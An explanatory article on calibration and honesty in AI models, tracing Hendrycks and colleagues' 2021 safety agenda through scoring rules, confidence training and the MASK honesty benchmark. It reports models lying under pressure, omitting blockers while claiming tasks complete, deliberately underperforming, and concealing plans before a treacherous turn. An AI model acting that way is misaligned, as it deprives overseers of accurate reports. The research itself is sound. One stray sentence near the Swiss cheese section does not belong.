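# Representative model outputs: calibration and honesty in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

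## What the 2021 paper asked for

Representative model outputs give a human monitor an accurate picture of an AI model's uncertainty and beliefs. How to get them is an open research problem in machine learning safety, and it covers both calibration and honesty. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. Hendrycks, Carlini and two colleagues, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, grouped the two under one name in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They wrote for other machine learning researchers, whom they hoped to draw into safety work.

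"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" sorts safety research into four areas. Robustness research builds models that withstand attackers and rare, extreme events. Monitoring research helps people notice hazards and inspect models. Alignment research tries to give models objectives that match human values. Systemic safety (the abstract uses an older name, "external safety") deals with a model's surroundings, such as the security of the computers it runs on and the judgment of the institutions in charge of it.

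"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" lists three problems under monitoring. The first is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs and uses unlike anything seen before. The second is representative model outputs. The third is hidden functionality, which covers backdoors planted in a model and abilities its designers did not know it had.

### Models, outputs and confidence

A model here is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. In doing so, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Any information it has computed about the input must be somewhere in the activations, but nobody can read them like a sentence.

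An image classifier shown an X-ray outputs a probability for each possible diagnosis. Similarly, a language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again.

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being right. For the classifier, this is the number beside the top diagnosis. For a language model, the measure is less obvious. We can use the probabilities of the words it produced, but a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, so a low probability for one sentence need not mean doubt about the fact in it. We can also ask the model how sure it is, but a reply like "about 80%" is just more generated text.

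Developers first train these models to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and a model that predicts human writing well will also predict common human mistakes. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the second model. This training rewards answers that raters like, which are usually but not always the right ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that advanced agents could become deceptive "simply because doing so may help maximize their human approval objective".

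Written reasoning has become a far more important kind of model output since "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" appeared in 2021. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now build systems that use extra computing power on intermediate steps before a final answer, with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. When those steps are written out as a chain of thought, a monitor has more to read and must check whether the reasoning, as well as the answer, gives a true picture of the model.

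### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues began by arguing that the people in charge of a deployed system need to know when to trust it and when to override it. This knowledge can help them prevent many failures. Without it, they may defer to the model too much and give up control they should keep.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also assumes that the people monitoring a model judge it by its outputs. The paper hardly states this premise, perhaps because it seemed too obvious in 2021. An operator making a decision sees the model's answer and little else, and the paper calls the weights behind that answer "inscrutable". This limitation comes from the available tools. If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its activations, monitors would depend much less on its outputs.

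The outputs therefore have to represent two things, one of which is the model's competence. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called for models that assess their "domain of competence", the set of inputs they can handle, and convey its limits by expressing uncertainty. Models in 2021 did this badly and were often overconfident. The paper's standard was calibration, as in weather forecasting. When a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.

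"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also asked for outputs that represent what the model believes. It reported that language models produced fluent explanations that were entirely made up, and gave different ones when asked again. They generated more misconceptions as they grew larger, and sometimes gave worse answers when they were capable of better ones. The last failure is the most troubling for a monitor, because a wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the right one.

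A model can be honest without being well calibrated, or the reverse. If it believes a popular myth and states it with 95% confidence, it is honest but badly calibrated. Another model's confidence might match its accuracy over ten thousand exam questions, yet it might lie about one matter where lying benefits it. That lie would barely change the average. Calibration and honesty therefore need separate tests, even though both are useful to a monitor for the same reason.

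The argument also depends on the word "belief", which "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not define for a machine. Such a definition is one of the paper's requests.

### The requests

On calibration they asked researchers to do four things:

- Improve calibration on ordinary test data, which resembles the data the model trained on.
- Improve it on data unlike the training data. They called this "the greater challenge".
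- Have models express uncertainty in language, including probabilities that depend on other events.
- Teach models to attach calibrated confidence to the sentences and paragraphs they write, where earlier work had dealt with single labels.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" illustrates conditional probability with a model that gives event A a 60% chance if event B occurs and a 25% chance if it does not. If B has a 50% chance of occurring, the overall probability of A is 42.5% (half of 60 plus half of 25). But a monitor who was given only the 42.5% figure would not know that it depends on B, or how likely A is once B has happened.

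On honest and truthful outputs they asked for four more:

- Build evaluations that catch a model being inconsistent.
- Build tools that detect when a model is making information up, or "hallucinating".
- Work out concretely what it means for a model to assert its true beliefs, or to give the right impression.
- Create training environments or training objectives that discourage models from stating falsehoods, repeating misconceptions and spreading disinformation.

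The argument for the inconsistency tests was that a model that contradicts itself must have asserted something it doesn't believe. Leaving aside answers in which the model declines to say, this doesn't quite follow. People often hold contradictory beliefs, and a language model may well do so too, so it could contradict itself while asserting only what it believes. An inconsistency shows that something is wrong with the outputs, but it takes further work to show that the model is being dishonest. The request about training is really about truthfulness, which depends on the facts and not on what the model believes.

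### Exposure to hazards, and the ratings

Hendrycks and colleagues held that monitoring reduces people's exposure to hazards, and explained the idea in a footnote using a wet floor as the hazard. Monitoring is like a warning sign, which keeps people who heed it off the floor. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor faster. Robustness is like being less vulnerable to a fall, as young adults are compared with the elderly. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous.

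Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote the same thought as an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called the risk equation "notional" and said the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact, so there is no use putting numbers in. The equation does show that reducing one factor lowers the risk even if the others stay the same.

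Take a radiologist who works with a classifier that misreads one scan in twenty. Calibrating the classifier corrects none of those errors. But if the errors gather among the scans with low confidence, she can reread those herself, and fewer patients suffer from the mistakes. (If the classifier reports 95% for every scan, it is perfectly calibrated and gives her no idea which ones to reread.)

An appendix to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" marks which risks and hazards each problem bears on. For representative outputs, it marks three kinds of risk: that an individual system will not operate reliably, that an organisation will not be able to run it safely, and that future systems and institutions will fail at longer-term challenges. It does not mark near-term risks to society and its institutions. Among hazards, it marks "known unknowns" (which people have identified but do not fully understand),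 "unknown unknowns" (which nobody has identified), and adversaries and deception. It does not mark emergence (hazards that appear only as a system grows or its parts combine) or long tails (rare and extreme events). The omission of long tails is odd, because rare events are where a model meets data unlike its training data, and the paper calls calibration on such data the greater challenge.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also rated each problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and called the ratings a rough sketch. Representative outputs got three dots for importance, as did the other two monitoring problems. This meant that progress "directly reduces risks from more plausible permanent catastrophes". Representative outputs got two dots for neglectedness, meaning that the problem receives some attention at leading conferences or that adjacent problems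 are hardly neglected. It also got two for tractability, meaning that researchers can expect to make progress reliably and continually. A third dot for tractability would have meant that there was obvious low-hanging fruit.

### What the academic wording left out

"Permanent catastrophes" is a strange phrase in a passage about the chance of rain. Hendrycks explained it in an October 2021 comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he thought talk of artificial general intelligence would put most academics off. So he and his coauthors avoided the term. They left existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, implicit or hinted at them with phrases such as "permanent catastrophe."

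He then stated how each problem connects to existential risk. For representative outputs, he wrote one sentence: "Making models honest is a way to avoid many treacherous turns."

A treacherous turn occurs when an AI system behaves well while people can still correct it, then turns on them once they cannot. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, a system can reach that point when its monitors clear it or when it becomes able to overpower them. The 2021 paper came close to this idea without using the term. Its discussion of hidden functionality includes digital organisms that evolved to detect when researchers were monitoring them and "play dead" until the monitoring ended, and cars that Volkswagen designed to get past emissions monitoring.

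Honesty would help because a turn of this kind depends on concealment. If a model asserts only what it believes, an operator can ask about its plans and get a true answer. Hendrycks's sentence does not mention calibration, though, and it is hard to see how calibration would help in the same way, since a model waiting to turn may be very well calibrated about everything except its intentions.

### The split of 2022

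The following year, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) covered much of the same material for readers who already cared about existential risk, but it separated honesty from calibration. It moved honesty into alignment as "honest AI" and kept calibration in monitoring as "interpretable uncertainty". Hendrycks and Mazeika used the same division that June.

| Problem | Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Rated by |
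|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative outputs | Monitoring | 3 | 2 | 2 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Honest AI | Alignment | 3 | 3 | 2 | Woodside and Hendrycks |
| Interpretable uncertainty | Monitoring | 2 | 1 | 2 | Woodside and Hendrycks |

The combined rating had hidden a difference between calibration and honesty. Woodside and Hendrycks estimated that many people already worked on calibration, perhaps about three times as many as on anomaly detection. They thought some parts of calibration research were still highly neglected, including calibration in the face of adversaries and the conditional probabilities that the 2021 paper had asked for. Honesty was a new area with little existing work, but they expected that to change soon because machine learning researchers readily accept the idea of faithful outputs.

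The new boundary is imprecise. A footnote acknowledges that lie detection belongs under monitoring and was grouped with honest AI for simplicity. Lie detection only reveals a model's lies, while making a model honest changes the model itself.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also lists criticisms of each area, without necessarily agreeing with them. One criticism of honest AI is that if developers select hard for models that are both powerful and honest, they may end up with models that tend to seek power and do not know it. This would undermine the plan to ask models about their intentions, because such a model would answer sincerely without revealing that it tends to seek power.

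The criticism of interpretable uncertainty is that calibration helps operators and inspectors but does not directly reduce the hazards inherent in the model, so the effort might be better spent on making the model less dangerous.

The 2021 paper pictures safety research as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. Even a model with good objectives may fail in an extreme event, or be compromised by an attacker through the software it runs on, so it matters that someone is monitoring it and can tell when something is wrong. Hendrycks and Mazeika added that it is simplistic to demand that all safety work reduce risk directly, since accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. Woodside and Hendrycks compared a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are unreliable, operators learn to ignore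 them and then miss real warnings. The layered approach has since become common practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described developers adopting "defence-in-depth", with safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards.

I find no fault with this answer as far as ordinary mistakes go.

In the Swiss cheese model, layers of protection work best when they fail independently. A classifier's errors in reading scans, for example, are unrelated to how alert the radiologist is. But a model that is hiding a plan also has a reason to misreport its confidence, so the same fault compromises both layers, and the confidence reports fail just when operators most need them.

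## Calibration, or confidence that matches accuracy

Calibration is easier to measure than honesty because testers don't have to determine what the model believes. They need questions with known answers, the model's answers, and its confidence in each.

### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

No test set holds enough answers at exactly 83% confidence to check whether 83% of them are right. Testers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

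Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of them that are right, and conf_b their average confidence. The root-mean-square version squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more:

Root-mean-square calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows.

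| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.13. The root-mean-square error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.15.

This model got 63 answers right. If it had given every answer 63% confidence, both errors would be zero, but its confidence would help a monitor no more than that of the classifier that reports 95% for every scan. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out this flaw in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Alongside calibration error, they report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Constant 63% confidence scores 0.5, the same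 as chance. The model in the table scores about 0.59, so its confidence helps a little in finding the mistakes, even though it is less well calibrated than the constant 63%.

Another common measure is the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Woodside and Hendrycks warned safety researchers against using it as the main summary of calibration, because it mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 80% is off by 15 points but gets a better score, 0.07. A laboratory could therefore report improving Brier scores just because its models were getting more questions right.

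### Temperature scaling and what breaks it

Modern work on calibration starts with image classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that deep networks were more accurate than the small networks of the 1990s but also far more overconfident. They proposed a simple remedy, temperature scaling.

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible label. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

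p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

If three labels have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the top label gets a probability of 84% when T = 1 and 63% when T = 2. Changing T never changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. The developer picks the T that best fits the outcomes on a set of examples kept out of training. Adjusting T alone did as well as much more elaborate methods on most of the tests that Guo and colleagues ran.

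T is chosen to suit one set of data and may not suit other data. If the hospital from the earlier example buys a new scanner with grainier images, the classifier's accuracy might fall from 90% to 70%, but T would stay the same. The raw scores may shrink a little on the grainy images, but there is no reason to expect them to shrink by the right amount.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on data that drifted steadily away from the training data, such as photographs with increasing blur and noise. Every method got worse as the drift grew. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary test data but then fell behind, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best. This was the state of the field when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) called calibration on unfamiliar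 data the greater challenge.

With language models, researchers could also ask whether a model can put its confidence into words. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer arithmetic problems and state its confidence as a percentage or a word. The training target was GPT-3's success rate on problems of the same type. After training on addition and subtraction, the model stayed moderately calibrated on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers. This was the first demonstration that a model could express calibrated confidence in words, but it covered only arithmetic.

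### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this scoring teaches models to bluff. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Over a thousand such questions, a model that guesses would score two or three points, while one that admits ignorance would score zero. Developers therefore encourage guessing when they select models by benchmark score or train them with right-or-wrong rewards.

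Their alternative is to announce a threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and a model with a 90% chance would gain 0.6.

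This argument explains bluffing well, but it doesn't by itself produce a model that can state how sure it is, because a single threshold requires only a yes-or-no decision. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) connect such thresholds to stated confidence in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Stating 70% is like agreeing to sit every exam with a threshold below 70% and declining all the others. Summing the points over all the exams, with a weight on each threshold, gives a reward for stated confidence.

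### Rewards for calibrated confidence

The Brier score, a poor summary of calibration, makes a better training signal because it is a proper scoring rule. If the real chance of being right is p and the model states c, its expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p. Overstating and understating both cost something. So it seems natural to train a model with the negative Brier score as its reward.

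Training with this scoring rule alone can reward a model for giving answers it knows are wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and states 60%. Its average reward is −(0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = −0.24. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0%, its confidence is exactly right and its reward is 0. The rule rewards accurate confidence in whichever answer the model gives, but it doesn't reward good answers over bad ones.

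*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) adds one point for a correct answer. The honest answer at 60% now earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, and the deliberate error still earns 0. In general, the honest answer earns p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never negative and rises with p, so the model always gains by trying to be right. The exam argument also leads to this reward if low thresholds get more weight than high ones.

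The incentive to answer honestly depends on how heavily the Brier penalty is weighted against correctness. Doubling the penalty while keeping the single point for correctness changes the honest answer's average score to 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the deliberate error again scores higher on hard questions.

Tan and colleagues checked whether this happens in real training, using three small open models. The table shows how accurately one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, answered questions about a set of documents from which the researchers had randomly removed two.

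| Reward in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving any correct answers. With the double penalty, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, much as the algebra predicts. Some responses were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. The theory predicts the size of the effect less well. The double penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to zero on another.

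In most of Tan and colleagues' runs, the models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident. On one mathematics set, the combined reward left Qwen 2.5 well calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. For a small model on familiar kinds of question, there is therefore a workable way to produce the calibrated confidence in words that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called for in 2021.

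When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model's confidence had moved toward the right average, but the model had not become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, which makes it a partial version of the model that always reports 63% confidence. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

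Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works by making the model's well-rewarded responses more likely. Before training, three models that Wang and colleagues examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of the answers were wrong. If a model rarely gives a confidence as low as 30%, training has few chances to reward it for doing so when that figure is accurate.

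So they added an earlier stage, in which the model learns from examples covering the full range of confidence. Each example's target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the mark for that response, which is 100% if correct and 0% if incorrect. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, a correct attempt gets a target of 80% and an incorrect one 30%, so the average target over all attempts is still 60%. Starting from this stage improved calibration error and AUROC for all five training methods they tried, with comparable accuracy.

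### What a model learns about its own accuracy

None of this shows what a model is learning when it learns to state its confidence. It might be learning to detect its own ignorance, or it might be learning that it does well in algebra and badly in anatomy, which a teacher could tell from its marks.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, designed a study to separate the two. They tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, and without a chain of thought, the model had to predict its accuracy, meaning the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from categories left out of training, though the arithmetic categories were close to those used in training.

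They also computed how consistent the model's answers would be:

Consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. High consistency usually goes with high accuracy, since a model that can answer correctly keeps giving the same answer. But a model that puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of about 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

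Before training, the confidence expressed in the models' text had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, with confidence measured by a probe on the models' activations. The improvement is large, but the comparison is a little unfair because the two figures measure confidence in different ways.

Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question lay from the training data, the more the models' trained confidence resembled their consistency. In arithmetic, one model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy and at 0.84 with its consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, its confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and at 0.94 with consistency, and it gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably picked the same wrong option. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained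 on arithmetic, the models' confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions.

Yax and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model has no access to the truth apart from what it has learned, and its training text contains falsehoods. The model may therefore be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a firmly held true one. They note a similar pattern in people's confidence about what they see.

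For the greater challenge of unfamiliar data, this is mixed news. Something does carry over to new subjects, and it is useful, because a model that wavers between options is more often wrong. Low confidence in an unfamiliar field is therefore a fair warning. High confidence is much weaker evidence, since it may only mean that the model would make the same mistake again. More training on more subjects would bring more questions close to the training data, but the unfamiliar cases are by definition the ones nobody trained on. (The transfer that Lin, Hilton and Evans found, from addition to multiplication, may have been a short step of the kind that works.)

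The study does not settle how far this holds for the strongest models. A large model that reasons at length can check its answer using a different method, and may catch some errors that a small model answering immediately cannot.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The best-known public record of calibration in frontier models is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and the leaderboard shows accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error, in percentage points. When the exam came out in early 2025, the models were less than 10% accurate and had errors above 80. By August 2025, the leader on Scale AI's leaderboard had 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50. On 24 November 2026, the leader on Scale Labs' leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39, and the runner-up had 46.5% accuracy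 and an error of 20.

A model's calibration error can fall because its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same. A model that attached 94% confidence to every answer would have an error of 89 if it got 5% right and an error of 39 if it got 55% right. The leading model's figures fit this explanation exactly, though they also fit others.

The runner-up's average confidence, by contrast, was at most 66.5%, because the root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. The model must therefore have expressed real doubt about many of its answers. Calibration also doesn't simply follow capability. The third-placed model was about as accurate as the runner-up but had an error of 51, and in August 2025 a model with 20.3% accuracy already had an error of 34.

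The exam's organisers admitted only questions that had stumped several frontier models of the time, which made those models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. Mistakes in the answer key also increase the measured calibration error, because a confident correct answer is then marked wrong. The Center for AI Safety has been cleaning up the questions in a separate version, HLE-Rolling, for use once models reach the highest score that these mistakes allow on the original.

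*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports results on a task less familiar to language models than an academic exam. Six frontier models had to match written answers to the ages of their authors, three to a session. Random matching gets one of the three right on average. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well above chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better than chance. The other three averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 right out of three while stating a mean confidence of 73% to 88%. One of them got every match wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with about 14 expected from guessing. That model consistently favored wrong answers, and confidence based on consistency can't detect this kind of error. This is one narrow task, so it can't show how common such failures are.

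## Honesty and how it differs from truthfulness

A model is honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it asserts only what is true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate both from accuracy, by which they mean that the model's beliefs are correct. If S is the model's statement, B its belief and T the truth, then:

- Honest: S = B
- Truthful: S = T
- Accurate: B = T

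A model that is honest and accurate is also truthful, but a model can say something true without being honest. Suppose a user asks four models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| Model believes | Model says | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Sydney, because the user has bet on Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra, because the user seems sure of it | No | Yes |

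Only the model that believes Australia's capital is Canberra but says it is Sydney has lied, if a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. The model that gives the right answer to flatter the user, while believing a different one, would pass any fact-check but mislead a monitor about what it believes. Ren and colleagues would call that a lie too, because they compare the statement only with the belief. Their definition also requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, but they build that intent into their test scenarios rather than checking for it in each answer.

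AI developers have often used "honesty" to mean all of this. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani et al., 2024) quotes an influential 2021 definition of honesty that begins with giving accurate information and then adds calibration. Under that definition, the model that sincerely believes in Sydney counts as dishonest, while the flatterer counts as honest.

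### Why calibration is not enough

A few lies among many answers barely affect a model's calibration. If a calibrated model answers 10,000 questions and lies on ten it would have got right, stating the same confidence as before, its expected calibration error rises by at most 10/10,000, or 0.001.

Lies can improve calibration. If a model attaches 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and could get 910 of them right, lying on ten of those 910 brings its accuracy to exactly 90%.

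A statement of confidence is also an assertion, so it can be honest or dishonest. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that a language model can be honest about its confidence, because they think it cannot introspect. They point out that a model can be nearly certain that the next words should be "I'm not sure" simply because those words are likely in that context. This describes models that haven't been trained to report confidence well, but it goes too far as a general claim, since Yax and colleagues' trained models predicted their own accuracy fairly well on subjects close to their training.

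### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a coding model runs three of a project's forty tests, sees them pass, and reports that every test it ran passed. The report is true and the model believes it, so the model is honest by definition, but a programmer who reads the report may ship broken software. Hendrycks and colleagues asked what it would mean for models to assert their true beliefs "or to give the right impression". The model in this example asserts its true belief but gives the wrong impression. A representative output has to give the right impression, and honesty in the narrow sense is necessary but not sufficient for that.

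Omissions raise the same difficulty and are more common. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A model that doesn't mention the missing file has asserted nothing about it, but if it also writes that the task is complete, that claim is false, and whether the model lied depends on what it believed. OpenAI seems to regard at least some of this behaviour as deceptive, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that many of them were bad reporting habits rather than determined concealment.

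A model that role-plays a pirate at the user's request does not assert that it has a ship, because the user knows it is a performance. But if a company has a chatbot pose as "Anna from customer support" and a customer who doesn't know this sincerely asks whether Anna is human, answering yes deceives the customer, even though the company wrote the part.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses an example from code to show a model giving worse answers than it could. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found that when a program already contained subtle bugs, their code-writing model tended to continue it with worse code than it was capable of. The model had learned to predict what comes next in a file, and buggy files tend to continue with more bugs.

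It is hard to call a model dishonest for writing a faulty function, because the function does not assert anything. Handing over code could imply "this is my best attempt", which would be false here, but the model had no training to make that claim. Developers do train today's assistants to help, so the implied claim is more reasonable for them, and a model that deliberately underperforms while presenting the result as its best work is dishonest in the ordinary sense.

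### Which of the two to aim for

Woodside and Hendrycks chose to focus on honesty rather than truthfulness. They argued that truthful AI usually combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Work on accuracy makes models more capable in general, which companies already pay for and which may bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Safety researchers who work on honesty alone can more easily avoid this side effect, though not entirely, since a good lie detector might uncover knowledge that lets people get more advanced behaviour out of a model.

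The history of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, supports their argument. At first, larger models did worse on it because they had absorbed more of the misconceptions. Ren and colleagues recount that even larger models then did better. A developer who treated TruthfulQA as a test of honesty would have concluded that its models were becoming more honest, when they may only have been learning more facts.

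Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argued for truthfulness in *Truthful AI*. Outsiders can check a statement against the facts, but to check honesty they would have to know what the system believes. That makes truthfulness a better basis for rules that regulators or courts must enforce. A company could also get around an honesty rule by training its chatbot to believe that the company's products are safe.

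Truthfulness seems easier to check than honesty for public claims about products, medicine or elections. That doesn't help much with the problem that worried Hendrycks, a model that conceals its plans until nobody can stop it. The facts about those plans are available only inside the model, so checking whether its statements about them are true is just as hard as checking whether they are honest.

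### The MASK benchmark

Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, built MASK to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, of which they published 1,000 and held back 500 to see whether developers were tuning their models to the test. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test works as follows:

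1. The model gets a pressure prompt, a realistic task in which a falsehood would be useful. For the poverty rate, this might be a speech for a politician who boasts of having ended poverty.
2. The model separately gets a neutral question about the same proposition, three times over. For yes-or-no propositions it also gets two indirect questions. If its answers disagree, the testers record that it has no belief.
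3. A second language model reads each response and determines which answer, if any, it commits to. A phrase like "some people say" commits to nothing.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model lied. Evasive responses and cases without a belief count as neither honest nor lies.

Some examples skip the neutral questions because the prompt supplies the facts. When the researchers labelled 150 cases by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. That is decent agreement, but too low to take differences of a few points between models seriously.

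| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest share of honest answers of any model in the study, but it still lied in more than a quarter of the examples. A single run also understates how many examples can lead a model to lie. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples and GPT-4o on 63.0%. All these models came out by early 2025, so the figures don't show how honest the frontier models of late 2026 are.

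The finding about size is likely to last longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to score lower on honesty. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for the honesty score.

Part of the negative correlation comes from how Ren and colleagues define the score, which is the share of examples without a lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, gets the best score in the study because it often has no consistent belief to contradict. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the analysis without the cases that lacked a belief. The correlation became weaker, and with ten runs per prompt it disappeared. So there is good evidence that greater size does not make models honest, but much weaker evidence that it makes them dishonest.

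### Do neutral answers reveal beliefs?

MASK defines a belief as the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, if it also gives the same answer to related questions. This is a sensible working definition. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if they have more settled views of the facts. The prompts that pressure the model to lie also contain no claims of new evidence, which might change what the model believes instead of tempting it to lie.

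The definition fails for a model that always lies about some topic. Suppose a developer trained a model to deny a massacre in every context. The model would give the same denial in neutral conversations and under pressure, so MASK would classify it as honest with an inaccurate belief. MASK detects lies that a prompt gives the model a reason to tell. It would miss a model that hides a plan from its operators for its own reasons, because that model would have reason to hide the plan in neutral conversations too.

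Ren and colleagues checked their labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards, out of character, whether its earlier response had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases, which shows that GPT-4o could usually recognise its own falsehoods when it was no longer under pressure. This is weaker evidence about its beliefs, because the follow-up closely resembles the neutral questions, and a model that lied in answering those could lie here too.

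### Lies told on instruction

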